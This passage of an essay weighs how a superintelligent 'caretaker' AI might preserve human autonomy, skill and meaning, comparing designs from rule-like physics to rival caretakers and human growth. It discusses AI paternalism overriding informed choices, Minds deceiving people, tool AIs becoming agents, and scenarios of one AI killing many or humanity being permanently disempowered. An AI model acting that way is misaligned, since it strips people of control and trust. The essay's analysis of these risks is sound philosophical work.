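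*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) comes closer to measuring achievement. In the study, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone and then, on a second day, another with ChatGPT 3.5. One group could only approve or reject the AI's ideas and drafts, a second supplied the idea and outline, and a third worked with the AI throughout. The students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied with the AI collaboration and expressed less pride in their stories. One wrote of feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

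Their stories were also worse than those of the students who worked with the AI throughout, which could explain some of their lack of pride. A superintelligence would write better stories. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to last as AI improves, because people want to exercise judgment and feel that a work is theirs. This is plausible, but an experiment with an old model cannot show that the difference will last.

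Other research is more encouraging. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews in which generative AI increased university students' motivation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes studies in which employees found work more meaningful when they treated AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. A caretaker could easily be a good teammate, but leaving people accountable would be harder because it would step in before the results became serious.

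### People who no longer have to work

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that once humanity had solved the problem of scarcity, it would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes this warning and compares how exposed jobs are to automation with how satisfying and meaningful workers find them. The most exposed jobs tended to be the less meaningful ones in estimates from 2013, but this pattern had disappeared in estimates from 2023, which included teaching and therapy among the exposed jobs. Exposure does not mean that anyone has lost a job, but it is no longer safe to assume that machines will take over only the less meaningful work.

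The classic study of people without work is discouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read but borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had dropped its fee. The comparison is limited, however, because the villagers were also very poor, which people under a caretaker would not be.

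Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives. Having money without needing to work evidently did them no lasting harm. Most winners keep working, though, so the survey is not evidence about people with nothing useful to do.

The most relevant evidence may be a 2014 German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, which found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. Presumably they no longer felt that they ought to have one. If so, part of the pain of not being needed comes from other people's expectations, and it might fade if nobody had to work. But retired people can look back on having been useful, which a child born under a caretaker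 could never do.

### "When Autonomy Breaks"

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) links the loss of skill to the loss of control. It imagines an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests and in effect places everyone under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult whom a court considers incapable. The argument rests on four assumptions: people have autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing it; AI will become smarter than people; people will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for oneself is illogical because it gives a worse result; and institutions will then come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones.

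The first and third assumptions conflict. If nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, it is logical to make your own decision and accept a worse result. Krook could say that people will be too tired or lazy to do what is best for them, as in some of the examples, such as dating apps that offer to choose partners for users who are bored with swiping. But then the problem is temptation, which people can sometimes resist if they see it coming.

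Krook defends the first assumption by discussing slave owners in the American South, who claimed that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's answer shows that the slave owners were wrong about how the slaves felt, but not that a person who really was happy under a caretaker would have lost more than they gained.

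Krook's main example of a conservatorship, that of the singer Britney Spears, has a similar limitation. Her father controlled her money and much of her life from 2008 to 2021, and for about the first ten years she kept performing. She told a judge, "I just want my life back." Her case shows how painful it can be to lose control of one's life, but she hated the arrangement and had reason to doubt that it was good for her. People under a successful caretaker might not hate their arrangement or have reason to doubt that it was good for them.

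Krook is more persuasive about skill. People who stop making decisions may get worse at making them, which gives them a better reason to let the AI decide next time. The evidence is thin. Krook cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But people may think less about a task because it is easy, and their ability may be unaffected. Liu and colleagues have better evidence that ability can suffer, though only over a few minutes.

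If the effect does build up over years, it would threaten each of the things people hope to keep. A person who never learned to persist could not enjoy Suits's difficult games for long, and a grandson who gave up on knitting would have no scarf to give. The loss would matter most to anyone hoping to take back control of humanity's future. Spears could remember running her own life because she was already an adult when her conservatorship began, but after a century of excellent care, there might be nobody left who had ever run a power grid or negotiated a peace treaty.

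## Caretakers designed to hold back

People might keep more of their skills and freedom under a caretaker that did less. Several writers have suggested ways for a caretaker to hold back, and their ideas are easiest to compare in a case where holding back would let people die.

The residents of a town beside a deep gorge want to fly through it in wingsuits, which let a falling person glide. The sport kills one flyer in a thousand each year, so someone who flies for thirty years has about a 3 percent chance of dying that way. Everyone who wants to fly is an adult who knows this. If the caretaker has abolished every other cause of death, people could keep flying for much longer, and someone who never gave it up would have an even chance of dying in the gorge within 693 years.

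### A caretaker like a law of nature

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky writes that he used to think courts followed earlier decisions, even when later judges knew more, merely out of respect for the past. He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, which is that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict what courts will do. On this view, the law is there to give people a stable setting in which to improve their own lives, rather than to make the world perfect.

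He suggests that a superintelligence could help in the same way, by giving people a world with better rules and then leaving them alone. People pray to anything that resembles a god, but they know that gravity makes no exceptions, so instead of asking it to spare their airplanes, they learn how it works and build better ones.

He uses an example about money to explain what is wrong with more personal help. An AI is designed to make sure you have at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. If you had done nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to how much you have. A different AI gives you a flat $1 million, and you earn your $999,750 on top. It gives you 4,000 times as much money but interferes less, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer.

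Suppose the caretaker secretly adjusts the wind in the gorge so that no more than one flyer in 100,000 dies each year. It would be rescuing 99 of every 100 flyers who made an otherwise fatal mistake. Flyers would then have as much reason to doubt their skill as climbers do when the protector god steadies their rocks.

Yudkowsky doesn't say whether the improved rules would let people risk their lives. One commenter on the essay wanted them to rule out accidental death, along with illness and asteroids. Another asked whether the AI would let people kill themselves. If the rules made a fatal fall impossible, the caretaker wouldn't be singling out the flyers, but it would still be protecting them from a risk they understood and accepted. That is hard paternalism, and building it into the laws of physics doesn't make it more respectful. A better rule, and one Feinberg could hardly object to, would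 keep the old physics inside the gorge and let any adult enter.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AIs a worldview in which reality is a simulation, and derives from it the unusually strict principle that an AI may offer a competent person help but never impose it, even to save a life. A flyer could turn down a safer suit, and the AI would not ground her at the mayor's request, because it would not act for one person against another. This AI would be more of a scrupulous assistant than a caretaker, since it would also accept being shut down, even when it was unclear whether the people giving the order had the authority.

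Predictable rules are also crude. A minimum age of 18 lets in a 19-year-old whose girlfriend has just left him and who doesn't care whether he lives, but keeps out a careful 17-year-old who has trained for years. A caretaker that judged each case could serve both better, but people would plead with it, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

Another commenter worried that any rules worth having would be too complicated for people to use. Yudkowsky replied that judges' reasoning is complicated too, but people can predict it because they think in similar ways. He would like human law to be short enough for one person to read in a month. That seems a good standard for a caretaker's rules too, though short rules leave gaps. If two flyers collide and one dies, for example, somebody has to decide whether the survivor harmed him.

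Whether fixed rules would end domination depends on what makes power arbitrary. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett argues roughly that power is arbitrary unless it is constrained by effective rules that everyone knows. On this view, a caretaker that could not change its rules would dominate nobody, even if some of the rules were bad. Pettit would also want people to control the rules. A caretaker that merely chose to keep its rules would fail both tests, since it could make an exception whenever it liked. A caretaker that pursued Luck's "optimal freedom" would fail them too, because it would decide for itself when to step in. However, if the rules were unchangeable, nobody could correct mistakes in them, which is why Yudkowsky had given up on a permanent consent rule.

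### Whether physics is a fair comparison

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a forum post, takes the comparison with physics further. The laws of physics govern every atom in your arm, yet you still decide when to raise it. The post argues that, in the same way, a superintelligence could foresee everything you do, or even do it for you, and the decisions could still be yours.

A superintelligence could also rewrite your mind, so the post needs a way to tell which decisions are really yours. Its method is to take every life you might have led, discard those in which something alters your brain or swindles you, and look at what you decide in the rest. A superintelligence cannot make these decisions for you, because an answer that ignored how you would decide would not be your decision. People are therefore still needed, at least to work out what they want.

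This is a decent reply to anyone who thinks human choices would become redundant by definition. It is less comforting in practice, because the post acknowledges that people might exist only in the superintelligence's imagination and still count as deciding. The caretaker could imagine thousands of histories, conclude that the town would have chosen to fly, and record the decision without anyone actually flying.

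A reader objected that people would lose their free will in another way, by deferring to the AI and never developing skills such as self-control. The author replied that the post was about whether human decisions become unnecessary, and that they don't. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the objection. Unlike gravity, a superintelligence could give advice, so flyers could ask it every morning whether the wind was safe. They would live longer than flyers who learned to read the wind, but after twenty years they wouldn't be able to read it themselves.

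Yudkowsky noticed this problem in 2009. If people believe help is reliable, they are no longer under pressure to use their own strength. The caretaker could pretend to be unreliable and rescue people anyway, but he rejects this because people may want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do. A caretaker that behaved like a law of nature would have to refuse to give the morning forecast, and some flyers would die without it.

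### A caretaker without a mind

Another way to hold back is to build a superintelligent caretaker that isn't conscious. Yudkowsky preferred this partly because he wanted humans to remain the main characters, but he also had ethical reasons. According to a summary of his essay *Nonsentient Optimizers* (2008), an AI that modeled people in enough detail might have conscious minds trapped inside it, and creating a new kind of person is a serious responsibility. Engineers could add consciousness to a machine later, but removing it might amount to killing someone.

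Designing the caretaker to lack consciousness is meant to answer the complaint about status. A pet has an owner, but a machine that isn't conscious would not be someone who could own or outrank the people it looks after. Kolodny would presumably agree. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and people who talked every day to something brilliant and courteous would probably feel outranked even if its engineers told them it wasn't conscious. If the engineers were right, people would also be unable to give affection in return for care, as Kittay's daughter did, because a caretaker that felt nothing could not receive it.

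Being unconscious would not make the machine less powerful. A company has no feelings but can still fire people, and an unconscious caretaker could close the gorge as firmly as a conscious one. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* claims that creating superintelligent agents would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe even if they were aligned, because its author strongly values autonomy. This is more a statement of values than an argument, but it identifies the problem more accurately. A more capable agent crowds people out by pursuing goals all around them, whether or not it feels anything.

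Perhaps, then, the caretaker should have no goals. Turchin and colleagues discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many narrow superintelligent tools do everything people need and none acts as an agent. The tools could include the surveillance needed to catch a rogue AI. Turchin and colleagues warn that the tools might become agents, because a tool is more efficient when it can act on its own.

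They also point out that a process without goals can still do great damage, as when market forces destroy traditional cultures more effectively than weapons can. In the town, wingsuit flying would end without a ban. The insurance service would set a price that no flyer could afford, the hospital service would decline to cover the gorge, and the delivery service would classify the suits as hazardous. Each tool would have done its narrow job correctly, but the flyers would be unable to fly and have nobody to argue with, which might be worse than having a master.

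### Several caretakers

With a single caretaker, people who object to its decision have nowhere else to turn. Turchin and colleagues describe an alternative, the "Multipolar Singleton", in which many superhuman AIs with different goals restrain each other. The AIs settle disputes by negotiation and jointly police any AI that tries to improve itself without limit, much as an immune system stops a cancerous cell from multiplying. Their different goals also guard against mistakes, because if the makers of one AI forgot something that people value, the makers of another may have remembered it.

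The outcome depends partly on how many AIs there are. Two might settle into a cold war. A few dozen might behave like countries, or even develop out of existing countries and keep their laws and territories. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether the balance would last or collapse into war or a dictatorship by one AI. One AI could also kill a great many people, perhaps with an engineered virus, before the others had time to react.

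A stable balance between rival caretakers might still give people no power. When two medieval lords kept each other from raiding a village, the villagers were safer, but they controlled neither lord. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) asks readers to think how it feels when their welfare depends on other people's decisions and they have "no come-back". If one caretaker closes the gorge and a rival reopens it, the flyers have a come-back of sorts, but only because the rival chose to help.

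People would gain more if they could choose their caretaker. Suppose there are five, a town can sign up with any of them, and each has a 30 percent chance of allowing wingsuits. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. But the same reasoning applies to things that nobody should allow. If each caretaker has a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving a laboratory that could start a plague, the chance that at least one will is nearly 5 percent.

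The obvious remedy is to let any one caretaker approve risks that people take only with their own lives, and to require all five to agree on risks to others. Whether one caretaker could approve wingsuit flying would then depend on whether it endangers only the flyers. The volunteers who climb into the gorge to recover the injured might well say that it endangers them too.

The caretakers' decisions would probably not be independent, either. Developers train AI systems on much of the same data, so the systems may share prejudices about dangerous sports. AIs that constantly trade would also have reasons to agree on common rules. A caretaker that cared only a little about wingsuits might give them up in exchange for something it wanted more, and nobody from the town would take part in the negotiations.

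### Growing up

Goertzel's nanny would leave after 200 years, whether or not people were ready. A caretaker could instead help people raise their own abilities until they no longer needed it. Yudkowsky hoped that humans would gradually become as intelligent as Banks's Minds and then decide for themselves what to do with the galaxy.

This design answers more of the critics' objections than the others do. Being a child isn't degrading, partly because childhood ends. Growing up would also give people something difficult to do and eventually a real say in the future, as long as the caretaker didn't simply edit the new abilities into their brains.

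The caretaker could hand over decisions as people became able to make them, and it would be sensible to start with a sport that kills only consenting adults. But the prospect of growth also gives the caretaker a new reason to close the gorge, because the better the future it can offer people, the harder it is to justify letting them risk that future to fly a wingsuit. A flyer who dies at 25 today loses perhaps sixty years, while one who would have grown into a Mind loses thousands, along with abilities she can't yet imagine.

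A worse problem is that some people will improve faster than others. Gillis, in a 2018 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues that the first person to adopt a mental enhancement would be better placed to invent the next one. If that person were selfish, they might leave everyone else far behind, and nobody could count on someone so altered to share ordinary human values. If Ana and her neighbors start out equally capable, and she improves by 10 percent a year while they improve by 5 percent, she will be about ten times as capable as they are after fifty years.

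When a commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* raised this problem, Yudkowsky suggested either fencing off people who grow too fast or slowing down their experience of time. The second idea would suit people who live as software. If the caretaker ran Ana at about half speed, she would live through six months while her neighbors lived through a year, and they would all improve by about 5 percent.

The idea is ingenious, but the caretaker would have to stay and run the clocks until everyone had finished growing, and new children would keep arriving. Slowing someone down is not paternalistic, since it protects her neighbors, but it is a lot to impose on a person who may only have been diligent.

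A later commenter objected that there would still be a caste system, because somebody would always be the most capable and the others would resent being overshadowed. People running at different speeds would also find it hard to stay friends. Raising everyone to the same standard would avoid this, but then nobody could stand out. The commenter proposed creating many new people who don't care about status, so that the original humans could feel special among them.

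People may also lack the resources to grow. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. If AIs leave humanity a tiny share of the universe, nobody will ever be able to grow to the level of the strongest AIs, even if the AIs look after people perfectly well. People could reach equality only if the caretaker gave up a large share of its resources or itself stopped growing.

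Some people won't want to become Minds. A flyer with a backup copy of her brain risks losing only an afternoon of memories, and some people in the town may prefer to stay as they are and keep the danger. They would still need protection from everyone who had outgrown them, so growth would only have replaced their engineered caretaker with a former neighbor.

### The designs against the objections

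Engineers could combine these designs, such as by fixing the rules and giving people a way to grow. The table shows each design separately, on the assumption that it works as intended. "Yes" means the design should satisfy most people who raise the objection.

| Design | Would people be like pets? | Would it dominate them? | Would they lose dignity? | Would life lack meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
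| AI Nanny | Partly answered: it doesn't keep people for its own benefit, but it passes them on to a smarter AI | No: people cannot dismiss it before its term ends | Partly: it avoids what a strong majority would reject, but one person's refusal counts for little | Partly: it does the vital work but leaves people to decide what kind of Singularity they want |
| CEV | Partly: its aims come from people, but it has the final say on what those aims are | No: nobody can appeal against its account of their wishes | Partly: it respects a wiser version of each person and may overrule the real one | Partly: it should leave people their own work if they would want that on reflection |
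| The Culture | Partly: people can leave, but those who stay depend on Minds that don't need them | No: nobody can vote the Minds out | Partly: people live almost as they like, but the Minds deceive some of them | Partly: love and games remain, but a Mind could do any useful job better |
| Law of nature | Yes: it manages nobody's life | Partly: it depends on whether the AI can change the rules and whether people control them | Partly: it depends on whether the rules let adults risk their own lives | Partly: effort has its full effect, but people may still stop learning skills |
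| No mind | Partly: nobody outranks people, but they still lack the final say | No: it can interfere just as much | No: it can still override an informed choice | No: it makes human work just as unnecessary |
| Several caretakers | No: people have several keepers instead of one | Partly: people gain power if they can switch, and lose it if the caretakers agree among themselves | Partly: someone whom one caretaker overrules can try another | No: five machines leave people no more to do than one |
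| Growth | Yes, for those who grow: they become the caretaker's equals | Partly: something has to restrain the fastest until the others catch up | Partly: it prepares people to decide for themselves, but may hold some of them back | Yes: growing is difficult, and those who do it help to shape the future |
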